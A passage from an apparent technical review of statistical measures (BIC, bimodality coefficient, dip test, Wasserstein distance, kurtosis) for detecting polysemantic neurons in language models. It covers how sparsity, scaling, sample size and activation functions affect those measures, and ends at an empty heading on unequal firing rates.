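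Adding a curve never makes the best possible fit worse, so choosing the number of curves requires a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of values, L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, and m is the number of parameters the model estimates. A model with k curves has k means, k widths and k − 1 free shares, since the shares must add up to one, so m is 3k − 1. The researcher fits models with different numbers of curves and picks the one with the lowest BIC. This method has no null hypothesis or p-value, although some researchers treat a large enough difference in BIC as strong evidence. *KitBase Expanded* (2026), a study of rice mutants, uses a threshold of 10.

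Each extra curve adds three parameters, so with 100,000 tokens BIC selects one only if it raises ln L by at least 1.5 × ln 100,000, or about 17. For the dice-and-poetry neuron, about ten of those tokens contain both concepts. Giving them a separate curve, instead of widening the one for poetry, raises ln L by about 55. So in this ideal case BIC should select four curves, one each for neither concept, dice alone, poetry alone, and both.

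The choice of penalty strongly affects the result. Freeman and Dale used Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which replaces ln n with 2, so an extra curve has to raise ln L by only 3. They ran 1,760 simulations with samples of 250 to 2,000 values, varying the distance between two groups, their relative sizes and the skewness. Using AIC to choose between one curve and two, they classified nearly all the distributions as bimodal.

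BIC is stricter, but when a distribution isn't an exact sum of a few bell curves, the number of curves it selects depends partly on how much text the researcher used. Suppose an extra curve slightly improves the fit to a skewed tail, raising ln L by an average of 0.001 per token. With 1,000 tokens, the total gain is 1, below the required 10.4. With 100,000 tokens, the gain is 100, above the required 17.3, so BIC selects the extra curve even though the neuron hasn't gained a concept.

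Heavy tails have the same effect. Two bell curves with the same mean and different widths add up to one peak with heavy tails, so a mixture model with two components can be the correct fit to a distribution with only one peak. The results on random projections showed that this shape can arise just because input vectors have different lengths. BIC may also select several curves to describe a neuron's response to a single feature whose strength varies continuously.

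### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient needs only the skewness s, the excess kurtosis K and the number of values n:

BC = (s² + 1) / [K + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))]

With many tokens, the coefficient is almost exactly (s² + 1)/(K + 3). A Gaussian has a coefficient of 1/3. A uniform distribution has no skewness and an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so its coefficient is 1/1.8, or 5/9. Researchers usually take a value above 5/9 (about 0.555) as a sign of two or more peaks.

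Two groups of similar size should give low kurtosis, while two groups of different sizes should give skewness. Kurtosis alone isn't enough. *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery* (2026) reports that unequal groups often have excess kurtosis near zero, and leaves kurtosis out of its model for that reason.

But distributions with one peak can be skewed too. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) constructed four sets of 100 values. A skewed set with one peak exceeded the threshold. It also had a higher coefficient than a similar set with two clear peaks, because the second peak made that set less skewed.

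An exponential distribution, which falls steadily from a peak at zero, has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, so its coefficient is exactly 5/9. The square of a Gaussian variable also has its only peak at zero, but its coefficient is 0.6. A neuron that responds to one graded feature could therefore exceed the threshold without having a second peak.

The coefficient also has no general null distribution, so 5/9 is a benchmark, not a significance cut-off. Pfister and colleagues suggest using the coefficient together with the dip test and trusting a finding of two peaks most when both methods agree. If they disagree, the researcher should look at the skewness, kurtosis and histogram. This is reasonable for a single experiment but difficult to do for 100,000 neurons.

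The results of these measures on example neurons have little to do with the number of concepts. The table gives the properties of each distribution without sampling error.

| Neuron | Concepts | Peaks | Gaussian components | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Rudeness only | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Dice and poetry | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.51 |
| One feature with exponential strength, no noise | 1 | 1 | No finite number fits exactly | 0.56 |

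The coefficient flags the determiner neuron, which has one concept and two peaks, but not the dice-and-poetry neuron, which has two concepts and four peaks. The flag is correct about the shape of the determiner neuron's distribution, but the lower peak isn't a second concept, because it contains all the tokens that aren't determiners.

### Counting components in Pythia

Sawmya and colleagues tested mixture models on real neurons as part of their experiment with splitting inputs into clusters. For neurons in the second up projection of Pythia-1.4B, they used BIC to choose the best number of Gaussians, from one to sixteen. They then checked whether this number predicted how much a neuron gained from having a separate pruned copy for each cluster. They measured the gain as the output error of the single pruned neuron divided by the error with the separate copies.

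The number of Gaussians had almost no linear relation to the gain, explaining at most 0.1% of its variation between neurons (R² ≤ 0.001). WD predicted the gain best.

This is evidence against the idea that each component corresponds to a different kind of input. If it did, neurons with more components should usually gain more when the inputs are split. However, a straight-line fit would miss a relation that rises and then falls, and the sixteen clusters may not match the groups relevant to a particular neuron's activation.

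BIC may also have mostly counted small irregularities. A nearly Gaussian neuron could need several curves to fit its tails, while a neuron with two widely separated groups could need only two. WD would be much higher for the second neuron because it measures how far the values are from those of a Gaussian. The result would then show that the size of a neuron's departure from a Gaussian predicts the benefit better than the number of curves needed to fit its distribution.

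Because the team measured improvement in pruning, neither result settles which measure is better for counting concepts.

### What labelled activations show

With labels, a researcher can plot a separate distribution for each concept instead of searching for groups in the pooled histogram. In an early example from 2021 work on CLIP, a member of Goh and colleagues' team labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to plot what activates certain neurons. He also noticed the change of regime between medium and strong activations, which needn't produce a second peak.

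*Neurons Speak in Ranges* studies this more systematically in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state, the vector that a model updates from layer to layer, rather than neurons inside an MLP. The model doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each of these coordinates separately, so there is less reason to expect any of them to correspond to a single feature.

The researchers used texts labelled by news topic, emotion or type of encyclopedia entry, and recorded each neuron's activation once per text. For GPT-2 and Llama, they recorded it when the model was predicting the label. Activations might therefore differ between classes partly because the model was about to produce different words.

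A neuron's activation values for any one class usually formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In GPT-2, the curves for different classes were often separate for the neurons that responded most strongly, and overlapped more for the others. But even the strongly responding neurons differed widely. On the news topics, neuron 480's curves were partly separate, while neuron 675's overlapped completely.

The paper reports near-zero skewness and near-Gaussian kurtosis for these separate curves, averaged over all neurons. These values aren't evidence that a neuron with several concepts has a Gaussian distribution overall, because they don't describe pooled histograms.

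The paper also uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a neuron's standardised values and that of a standard Gaussian. The paper counts a distribution as practically normal if this gap is at most 0.1, and between 94% and 100% of GPT-2's neurons passed, depending on the dataset. It argues that separate clusters of activations would have lowered the pass rate, but the threshold is too lenient to guarantee that. Two equal groups whose means are four standard deviations apart would pass with a gap of about 0.099, even though their distribution has two obvious peaks.

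The paper describes the overlap between concepts as limited, but the amount varies a lot between models. The researchers measured how much the two distributions overlapped for every pair of classes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with overlap below 25% and the percentage with overlap above 75%.

| Model and dataset | Little overlap | A lot of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopedia entries | 85.9% | 3.8% |
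| BERT, emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| BERT, news | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2, emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2, news | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama, encyclopedia entries | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama, emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama, news | 17.9% | 28.1% |

Llama's distributions for the emotions mostly overlap, so a researcher could rarely tell from a single activation value which emotion the text expressed. According to the paper, overlap prevents its method from fully separating the concepts in a polysemantic neuron.

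### Removing a range instead of a neuron

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* also tests whether these distributions help researchers remove one concept while leaving others intact. For each class, the method selects the neurons with the largest average activations, taking the top half in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama. It then sets a selected neuron to zero only when its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for that class. The comparison method sets the same neurons to zero on every text.

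The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the target class and, on average, on the other classes.

| Model and dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range only | Others, whole neuron | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
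| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Removing a range of activations did about as much damage to the target class as removing whole neurons, and less to the other classes. It also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text. Removing ranges raised Llama's perplexity from 7.0 to about 8, while removing whole neurons raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8. In BERT, neither method had much effect on accuracy for the other classes.

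The one exception among the GPT-2 results was confidence on news topics. The model's average confidence in the correct answer for the other classes fell by 22 percentage points with ranges and by 16 with whole neurons, although accuracy fell less with ranges.

The similar damage to the target class largely follows from the method's design. If the values for a class are Gaussian, a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean contains about 98.8% of them, so the two methods do nearly the same thing on texts from the target class.

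The smaller damage to other classes is more informative because it shows that some of their values fall outside the target range, but this can happen without separate groups. If another class has the same spread and a mean 1.5 standard deviations away, about 84% of its values are still inside the range. The method leaves the other 16% unchanged, even though the two classes would form one peak if they were equally common. A useful control would set the same number of values to zero without choosing them by concept, to show how much of the benefit comes from changing fewer values.

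These experiments also don't show that the neurons respond to unrelated concepts, since the rudeness neuron would have a different range for each degree of rudeness.

### Why the groups disappear without labels

Scale is part of the reason, as it was for the neuron that seemed to detect paper titles. If a plot gives every class's curve the same area, a class that covers 1% of tokens looks as prominent as one that covers 50%. In a pooled histogram, the rarer class's curve is one fiftieth as high if both classes have the same spread. Labelled datasets also tend to contain their chosen concepts far more often than ordinary text does.

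Even large groups can merge into a single peak. Suppose a neuron responds to four equally common news topics, with means at 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1 within each topic. Plotted separately, the topics differ clearly, and the first and last barely overlap. But each topic fills the space between its neighbours, so the pooled histogram has one broad peak at 2.25. The dip is zero, and the bimodality coefficient is 0.44, well below the threshold.

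A mixture model could still detect that this histogram isn't a single Gaussian, because its top is too flat. With enough tokens, it might also recover the four topics, assuming each topic's values are Gaussian. We can't confirm that assumption from the pooled histogram, because a single graded feature could produce the same flat top.

With more concepts, even this clue can disappear. Suppose a neuron responds to many concepts, each token contains one of them, and the neuron's average responses to the concepts follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 2. If the activations for each concept are also Gaussian, with a variance of 1, the pooled distribution is a single Gaussian with a variance of 3. Labeling the tokens by concept could reveal large differences between the concepts, but the histogram has one peak, and BIC should select only one component however many tokens the researcher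 collects.

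## How do sparsity, scale and sample size change the results?

A neuron's WD, kurtosis and number of peaks can all change while the neuron still responds to the same concepts. These measures depend on how common those concepts are in the text, whether researchers record values before or after the nonlinear function, how many tokens they collect, and whether a few extreme values stretch the scale.

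### Zeros after the nonlinear function

ReLU creates a spike at zero in the histogram of activations, which affects most of these statistics even in a neuron that responds to nothing. If a neuron's pre-activations are Gaussian noise centred on zero, ReLU raises its WD from 0 to 0.42, its excess kurtosis from 0 to 2.4 and its bimodality coefficient from 0.33 to 0.68. That WD is higher than the determiner neuron's pre-activation WD of 0.32, and the bimodality coefficient is above the 5/9 threshold even though the distribution has only one peak.

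Now take a neuron without noise that responds to a single on/off feature, and make the feature rarer:

| Firing rate | WD |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.01% | 0.81 |

When the feature is very rare, almost all the standardised values lie close to zero. WD then approaches the average distance between a Gaussian value and zero, which is √(2/π), or 0.80. It is slightly higher at 1% because the few active values, about ten standard deviations out, add to the average distance. The limit is the same if the neuron responds to two or ten rare features, since nearly all its values are still zero. After ReLU, a WD near 0.8 may therefore show only that a neuron is rarely active.

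The bimodality coefficient of a noiseless on/off feature is exactly 1 at any firing rate, which correctly reflects the distribution's two spikes. If the feature's strength instead follows an exponential distribution whenever it is present, the histogram has a single peak, with a spike at zero and a tail that falls steadily to the right. The coefficient is then 0.56 if the feature is always present, 0.73 if it is present on 10% of tokens and 0.75 if it is present on 1%. For a low firing rate p, squared skewness is about 4.5/p and kurtosis is about 6/p, so the coefficient tends to 4.5/6, or 0.75. A rare graded feature can therefore raise a neuron's coefficient well above the threshold without adding a second peak.

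The dip test avoids this mistake. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012), a set of lecture notes, allows a one-peaked distribution to have a spike at its peak, so this neuron's dip is zero. Strong skewness doesn't cause false alarms either. In a test run published by the R Project (2024), the cubes of 301 values from an exponential distribution, which are extremely skewed but have one peak, gave a p-value of 1.

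A Gaussian mixture can fit exact zeros with a curve centred on zero, and the likelihood grows without limit as that curve narrows. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum width, but then the number of curves that BIC selects can depend on that minimum.

### The same rare feature before the nonlinear function

Researchers can avoid the spike by recording pre-activations, as Sawmya and colleagues did. In pre-activations, however, noise can hide a rare feature. Suppose a feature raises a neuron's pre-activation by 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The two groups of tokens are so far apart that the distribution has two peaks at every firing rate in this table:

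| Firing rate | WD | Excess kurtosis | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 4.1 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 24 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 8.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | Below 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

At a firing rate of 0.1%, the neuron is an almost perfect detector, since a cut-off at 5 would separate nearly all the tokens correctly. Yet its WD of 0.04 is lower than the 0.050 of the neuron that Sawmya and colleagues picked at random from Llama-2-7B. Its excess kurtosis of 8.2 is clearly above a Gaussian's 0, but its bimodality coefficient is less than half a Gaussian's 0.33.

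If this neuron has a bias of −4, ReLU removes almost all the noise, while the statistics in the table stay the same. At a firing rate of 0.1%, the activations after ReLU have a WD of 0.82 and an excess kurtosis of about 1,100. For the same neuron and text, WD is therefore about twenty times higher after ReLU than before it. A paper that reports WD or kurtosis needs to say whether the values were recorded before or after ReLU.

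Pre-activation WD is insensitive to rare features, which may also explain part of the link between Wasserstein neurons and grammar. Determiners, prepositions and punctuation are among the most common tokens in English text. A neuron that detects one of them can have a high WD, but a neuron that detects a rare chemical term just as cleanly can't, unless its response is enormous. Ranking neurons by WD would then favour grammar even if neurons for rare concepts were just as specialised. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* compared high-WD neurons with random and low-WD neurons, but neither control matches them for how common their features are. Comparing them with neurons for equally common features that aren't grammatical would help to show how much of the link is due to frequency rather than grammar.

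### How many tokens a second peak needs

When all the smaller groups lie on one side of the main peak, the dip can't exceed half of those groups' combined share of the tokens. MIT's notes also prove that the dip is at least half the share of the second most common value. A noiseless neuron with one on/off feature therefore reaches the upper limit exactly, if the feature is present on no more than half of tokens.

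We can work out how much text the test needs by comparing this limit with the value a dip must exceed to be significant. MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015) gives a formula for the 5% critical value with n independent values:

critical dip = (0.546 − 0.338/√n) / √n

The formula comes from a fit to simulations with 500 to 5,000 values, but it also works well below that range. For n = 100 it gives 0.051, and the R Project's own simulation also gave 0.051. Setting the critical value equal to half the feature's firing rate gives the minimum number of tokens:

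| Firing rate | Largest possible dip | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | About 105 |
| 1% | 0.005 | About 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | About 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | About 120 million |

Making a feature ten times rarer multiplies the number of tokens needed by about 100. At a firing rate of 0.1%, the 1.2 million tokens would include about 1,200 examples of the feature, but someone with labels could see the neuron's response clearly from a few dozen. These are the most favourable cases. Noise spreads out the smaller group, which shrinks the dip and increases the amount of text needed.

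The last two rows go beyond the published critical values, which stop at samples of 72,000 values in the standard software, according to Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*. Extrapolating is reasonable, because the Hartigans proved that the dip of a uniform sample, multiplied by √n, approaches a fixed distribution as the sample size n grows. But computation could be an obstacle, because samples above 100,000 values take a lot of time and memory, according to the page for a Python version of the test on PyPI, a repository of Python software. An interpretability researcher might want to run the test on each of 100,000 neurons.

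### Too many tokens, and tokens that aren't independent

In a very large sample, by contrast, almost any departure from a single peak is statistically significant. With 100 million tokens, the number Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2, a dip above about 0.000055 is significant. A side peak with 0.011% of the tokens could produce a dip that large, and so could irregularities that have nothing to do with concepts.

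Rounding, for example, can make the test reject a single peak. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has only 128 distinct values from 1 up to 2. Suppose a neuron's activations are perfectly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher records them in this format. The two most common values, about 1.008 and −1.008, each have about 0.19% of the tokens. The dip is therefore at least 0.0009, and the test will reject a single peak once the researcher has about 340,000 tokens. The rejection is formally correct, since the rounded values do form separate spikes, but the spikes come from the number format rather than the neuron. With samples this large, it makes more sense to look at the size of the dip than at its statistical significance.

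The critical values also assume independent data. According to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012), the published table comes from 1,000,001 simulated samples of each size, each made up of independent draws. Tokens in a text are not independent. For example, a passage in French usually continues in French.

Suppose French makes up 0.1% of the tokens and always comes in passages of 500. A sample of 1.2 million consecutive tokens would contain 1,200 French tokens on average, but only 2.4 French passages. If the passages occur independently, there is a 9% chance that the sample contains no French at all. In the extreme case where a neuron's value stays the same throughout each passage, the sample would have only 2,400 independent values. The critical dip should then be about 0.011 instead of 0.0005, so a researcher who used the smaller number would find far too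 many extra peaks. Taking one token from each of many documents would largely avoid this problem, but it requires much more text.

WD and kurtosis have no built-in threshold that falls with n, so more text mainly makes them more accurate. In a small sample, WD is too high on average. For n independent values drawn from a Gaussian, the average WD from that Gaussian is about 1.3/√n, though standardising the sample first makes it smaller. This is about 0.04 with 1,000 tokens, as much as the rare feature in the earlier table produced, and about 0.004 with 100,000.

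Kurtosis can take much longer to settle because it depends on the rarest tokens. Suppose a feature is present on 0.01% of tokens and raises a neuron's value by 30 noise standard deviations. A sample of 10,000 tokens contains one example on average. If it contains none, which happens 37% of the time, the excess kurtosis is about 0. With one example it is about 68, and with two about 116. Two researchers with equally large samples from the same source could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this neuron.

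### Shifting, stretching and outliers

Most of these statistics don't change if you add a constant to a neuron's values or multiply them all by a positive number. Skewness and kurtosis divide by the standard deviation, and the bimodality coefficient depends only on those two and the sample size. The dip depends on the heights of the cumulative curve, and stretching the horizontal axis doesn't change them. In a mixture model, stretching changes the log-likelihood by the same amount for any number of curves, so the number with the best BIC stays the same.

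WD is the exception because it measures distance along the activation axis, so it depends on scale. A perfectly Gaussian neuron with a standard deviation of 5 has a WD of about 3.2 from a standard normal distribution. Sawmya and colleagues standardised every neuron because output ranges varied a lot between neurons.

Standardising uses the mean and the standard deviation, and a few outliers can have a large effect on both. In the next table, 99.9% of a neuron's values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 0.1% are outliers:

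| Size of the outliers | Overall standard deviation | WD | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 30 | 1.38 | 0.23 | 223 |
| 100 | 3.32 | 0.58 | 822 |

The ordinary values are the same in every row, but in the last row, dividing by 3.32 squeezes them into a narrow band around zero. This puts them far from the values of a standard Gaussian, so WD is higher than for two equal spikes. Rare tokens usually have little effect on WD. Here the outliers still contribute little directly, but they raise WD by changing the scale of the other 99.9% of values.

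Scaling the values by their median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) instead would give a WD of about 0.10 in the last row. This wouldn't work after ReLU for a neuron that is zero on more than three quarters of tokens, because its interquartile range would be zero.

Outliers can also affect mapping difficulty (MD). Sawmya and colleagues chose not to divide each neuron's output gaps by the largest gap, because a very small number of samples made that gap far larger than the others. But MD still divides the distances between inputs by the largest distance. One unusually long input vector could double that distance and so roughly double the MD of every neuron in the layer. This would hardly change the ranking of neurons within the layer, but MDs might not be comparable between layers. Liu and Han found such vectors in their search for non-Gaussian directions.

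### Changing the number of peaks

Shifting or stretching a distribution preserves the number of peaks, but a curved transformation may change it. A histogram is taller where the values are packed more densely, and a curved transformation packs them closer together in some places and spreads them out in others.

Researchers often plot activations on a logarithmic scale so that small and large values are both visible. Suppose half of a neuron's activations come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01 and half from one with a mean of 1. The ordinary histogram falls steadily from a single peak at zero, while the histogram of the logarithms has two clear peaks, one for each group. Both plots are accurate, so the number of peaks depends on the scale.

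GELU can remove peaks from a neuron's activation distribution. If a neuron has one group of pre-activations around −3 and another around −6, the distribution has two peaks before GELU. After GELU, almost all of those values lie within a few hundredths of zero, where the two groups overlap.

GELU can also create a peak where there was none. As the pre-activation rises from a large negative number, GELU's output falls from almost zero to a minimum of −0.17, at a pre-activation of about −0.75, and then rises. The curve is nearly flat both around this minimum and far to the left, so many different pre-activations give outputs close to −0.17 or zero. If the pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 2, about 10% of the activations lie between −0.17 and −0.154, and about 7% lie between −0.004 and 0. Activations between these ranges are spread much more thinly. The activations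 therefore have two peaks, although the pre-activations have one and the neuron may not respond strongly to any feature.

### Activation functions and model size

The activation function may also change what a network learns, and therefore its pre-activations. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* compares Wasserstein neurons from the second MLP block of OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, with those from the same block of Pythia-1.4B, which uses GELU. In OPT, the main peak is roughly Gaussian and lies below zero, with a slightly irregular tail of positive values. In Pythia, the main peak is close to zero, and the negative values form more distinct peaks.

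This difference may arise because ReLU outputs zero for both −1 and −5, so the network can't use the distinction, and a token with a negative pre-activation gives the neuron no training signal. GELU gives different outputs for −1 and −5 and passes on some training signal for both, so training can arrange the negative values in a useful way. The paper describes the OPT result as consistent with ReLU's clamping. But different organisations trained the two models, which differ in more than activation function. A better test would be to train the same model twice, once with each function.

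Another of the paper's experiments suggests that smooth functions differ most from ReLU in the negative range. Replacing SiLU with ReLU for only the positive pre-activations of high-WD neurons barely changed perplexity. The positive values are still important, since setting them to zero did more damage than setting the negative values to zero.

Two models with smooth activation functions can also differ. For the neurons with the highest MD, the team recorded the signs of the two outputs for the pairs of tokens that each neuron separated most. In Pythia-1.4B, both outputs were negative for at least 30% of these pairs in every layer but one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most common pattern in every layer was one positive and one negative output. The team selected a smaller share of neurons and pairs in Llama, so the results aren't exactly comparable.

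Pre-activation WD has a further drawback in a model with ReLU, because it counts differences between negative values that never reach the next layer. A ReLU neuron with two peaks below zero could have a high WD and still output zero on nearly every token.

The same paper reports WD for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, again in the second MLP block. Larger models generally had a higher maximum and average WD.

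The rise in the maximum WD is weak evidence that larger models have more unusual neurons. The second block has 2,048 neurons in the smallest model and 20,480 in the largest. Even if the WDs in both blocks came from the same distribution, the largest model would have the neuron with the highest WD about 91% of the time, because it has ten times as many neurons. The average WD doesn't tend to rise with the number of neurons in this way. However, the second block is a third of the way through the smallest model, which has six blocks, and near the start of the largest, which has 36, so some of the difference could come from depth instead of size. Neither trend shows that neurons in larger models respond to more concepts.

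### Can WD values be compared across models?

A neuron's WD depends on the text used to measure it. If the feature in the earlier table were French, the neuron's WD would be 0.04 on text that is 0.1% French and 0.52 on text that is 10% French. That is about the difference between Sawmya and colleagues' random neuron and their Wasserstein neuron. The fall in WD when they split the inputs into clusters also shows this dependence, because the neuron's weights were the same for every cluster.

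Both papers computed WD on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2. A neuron that responds to computer code or informal chat might look Gaussian on these articles and highly irregular on other text. Using the same articles for two models makes the comparison fairer, but different tokenisers still split the text differently, which changes how often each feature occurs.

The results also depend on where a matrix is in the network. Most down projections in Llama-2-7B have no high-WD neurons, and their inputs are very different from those of other matrices because they have already passed through the nonlinear function. A threshold such as 0.3 might pick out unusual neurons in one matrix and none in another.

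Both papers avoid some of these difficulties by ranking neurons within a layer instead of using a fixed threshold. All the neurons in a layer process the same tokens, and an outlier in the inputs affects many of them at once. But a ranking always produces a top 1%, even in an untrained layer where every neuron is close to Gaussian, and it still favours neurons with common features over those with rare ones. The safest comparisons follow one layer of one model through training on the same text, as both papers did with the saved copies of Pythia-1.4B.

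The table shows how each statistic changes. "Before" means values recorded before the nonlinear function, which include some noise, and "after" means values recorded after ReLU has removed most of that noise.

| Statistic | As features become rarer | Shifting and stretching | Outliers | More tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WD | Before: falls to 0. After: approaches 0.8 | No effect if standardised | Extreme ones raise it by squeezing the other values | Removes a small upward error |
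| Skewness and excess kurtosis | Before: can rise, then fall to 0. After: grow without limit | No effect | Very sensitive | Unstable until there are many examples of each rare feature |
| Bimodality coefficient | Before: can fall below a Gaussian's. After: can exceed 5/9 with one peak | No effect | Can rise or fall | Unstable for the same reason as kurtosis |
| Dip test | Dip is at most half the share of tokens in the smaller groups | No effect | Changes by no more than the share of outliers | Critical value falls roughly as 1/√n |
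| Gaussian components chosen by BIC | Misses a group with too few tokens | No effect, unless the software fixes a minimum width | Can add components | Tends to add components |

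## Do the statistics recover polysemanticity when the features are known?

To measure how much a statistic depends on the number of features, you need neurons whose features you know. Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, but in a small artificial network the experimenter creates the features and can measure how each neuron responds to each one. This also avoids arguments about which features count as "unrelated". Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that if the input features are independent random variables that don't interact when the data are generated, we can confidently call a neuron that combines them polysemantic.

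### Measures of sharing

In the main toy network of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer than n dimensions, and the network is trained to rebuild the list from the compressed version. Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance that the experimenter chooses.

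Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension feature i has to itself, which they call its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The sum adds up how far each feature, including i itself, extends along that direction. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two features in opposite directions have 1/2 each if nothing else overlaps them, and the five features in the pentagon have 2/5 each.

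Dimensionality describes a feature, so it can't identify a polysemantic neuron. In the earlier example of two features along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer, each feature has a dimensionality of 1, although both neurons are polysemantic. This toy network also has a linear compressed layer, so you can rotate that layer without changing the output.

Elhage and colleagues therefore built another version with a ReLU in the compressed layer. W gives each neuron's weight on each feature, and a neuron with weight on more than one feature is polysemantic. They used ten features and five neurons, made each feature 25% less important than the one before, and varied how often features were present. Each network they show had the lowest error of the 1,000 they trained for that case.

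| Inputs on which each feature is present | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 |
| 8% or less | 0 | 5 |

When features are present in 4% of inputs or less, each feature corresponds to a different pair of neurons. Five neurons make exactly ten pairs, one for each feature, so each neuron responds to four features.

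Scherlis and colleagues use a quantity they call capacity. It is algebraically the same as dimensionality, so it also describes a feature and doesn't change if you rotate the layer.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, measure neurons instead. They create 512 features, each present on one input in 64 by default, and use a fixed random matrix to squeeze them into 64 dimensions. A layer of ReLU neurons reads the result. The network has to recover the original features, their absolute values, or a different random projection of them. To score a neuron, the team switches on one feature at a time at full strength and records the neuron's activation:

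r = largest activation / sum of all positive activations

A neuron that only one feature can activate has an r of 1, and one that responds equally to four features has an r of 1/4. They call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, and say this threshold is arbitrary.

### The kurtosis of the inputs

Scherlis and colleagues found that polysemanticity is more common when the input features have high kurtosis or are rarely present. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σvᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. If the features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the average error is:

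(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here k is a feature's kurtosis without subtracting 3. The first term is the loss from giving features the wrong weight, and the second is the loss from interference between them. A high k makes the first loss relatively larger, so it becomes worthwhile to represent more features despite some interference.

If the features' kurtosis, k, is 3 or less, every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. Above 3, features can share dimensions, and the most important feature that shares can be up to (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one that does. For a feature that is present with probability p and then uniform between −a and a, k is 9/(5p), so sharing begins once features are present on less than 60% of inputs. The largest possible importance ratio is 8.5 when features are present on 10% of inputs and about 90 when they are present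 on 1%. The team also trained networks with ReLU and GELU neurons and found broadly the same pattern.

This is the kurtosis of the features that enter the network, not of a neuron's own values. Features with higher kurtosis make the network more likely to develop polysemantic neurons, but a neuron that adds up more features of the same kind has lower kurtosis itself.

Kurtosis and polysemanticity can also rise together. If a network's on/off features become rarer, going from 10% of inputs to 1%, and a neuron that responded to one of them now responds equally to five, its excess kurtosis rises from 5.1 to 19. Someone who took high kurtosis as a sign of a single feature would wrongly conclude that the neuron had become less polysemantic.

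### Equal firing rates

Kurtosis works best on pre-activations that are a sum of independent features with the same firing rate, without noise. A neuron's excess kurtosis is then one feature's excess kurtosis divided by N, the effective number of features. For equal responses to on/off features that are each present on 1% of inputs, the statistics are:

| Number of features | Excess kurtosis | WD |
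|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 48 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.76 |

Kurtosis ranks these neurons correctly, with lower values for neurons with more features. WD also falls slightly as features are added, so the neuron closest to a Gaussian is the most polysemantic here. Sawmya and colleagues interpret WD the opposite way.

The gap in kurtosis is much smaller when a layer has many more features than dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues use 512 features and 64 dimensions. If a neuron's weights in that setup point exactly along one feature's direction, and the other 511 directions are random, each of those has an average squared overlap of 1/64 with that direction. Together, the other features contribute about eight times the variance of the intended feature, and N is about 59. A single feature has an excess kurtosis of 110, so the neuron's pre-activations have an excess kurtosis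 of only about 1.9, compared with about 0.6 for a neuron with random weights. The aligned neuron still has the higher kurtosis, but noise or a small difference in firing rates could easily reverse the order.

With a bias of −0.5, ReLU would almost certainly zero the neuron's response to each of the other features when that feature appears alone. The neuron would then have an r of 1 and count as perfectly monosemantic, although its pre-activations combine an effective 59 features. So the "ground truth" for this neuron depends on whether you measure it before or after ReLU.

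### Unequal firing rates

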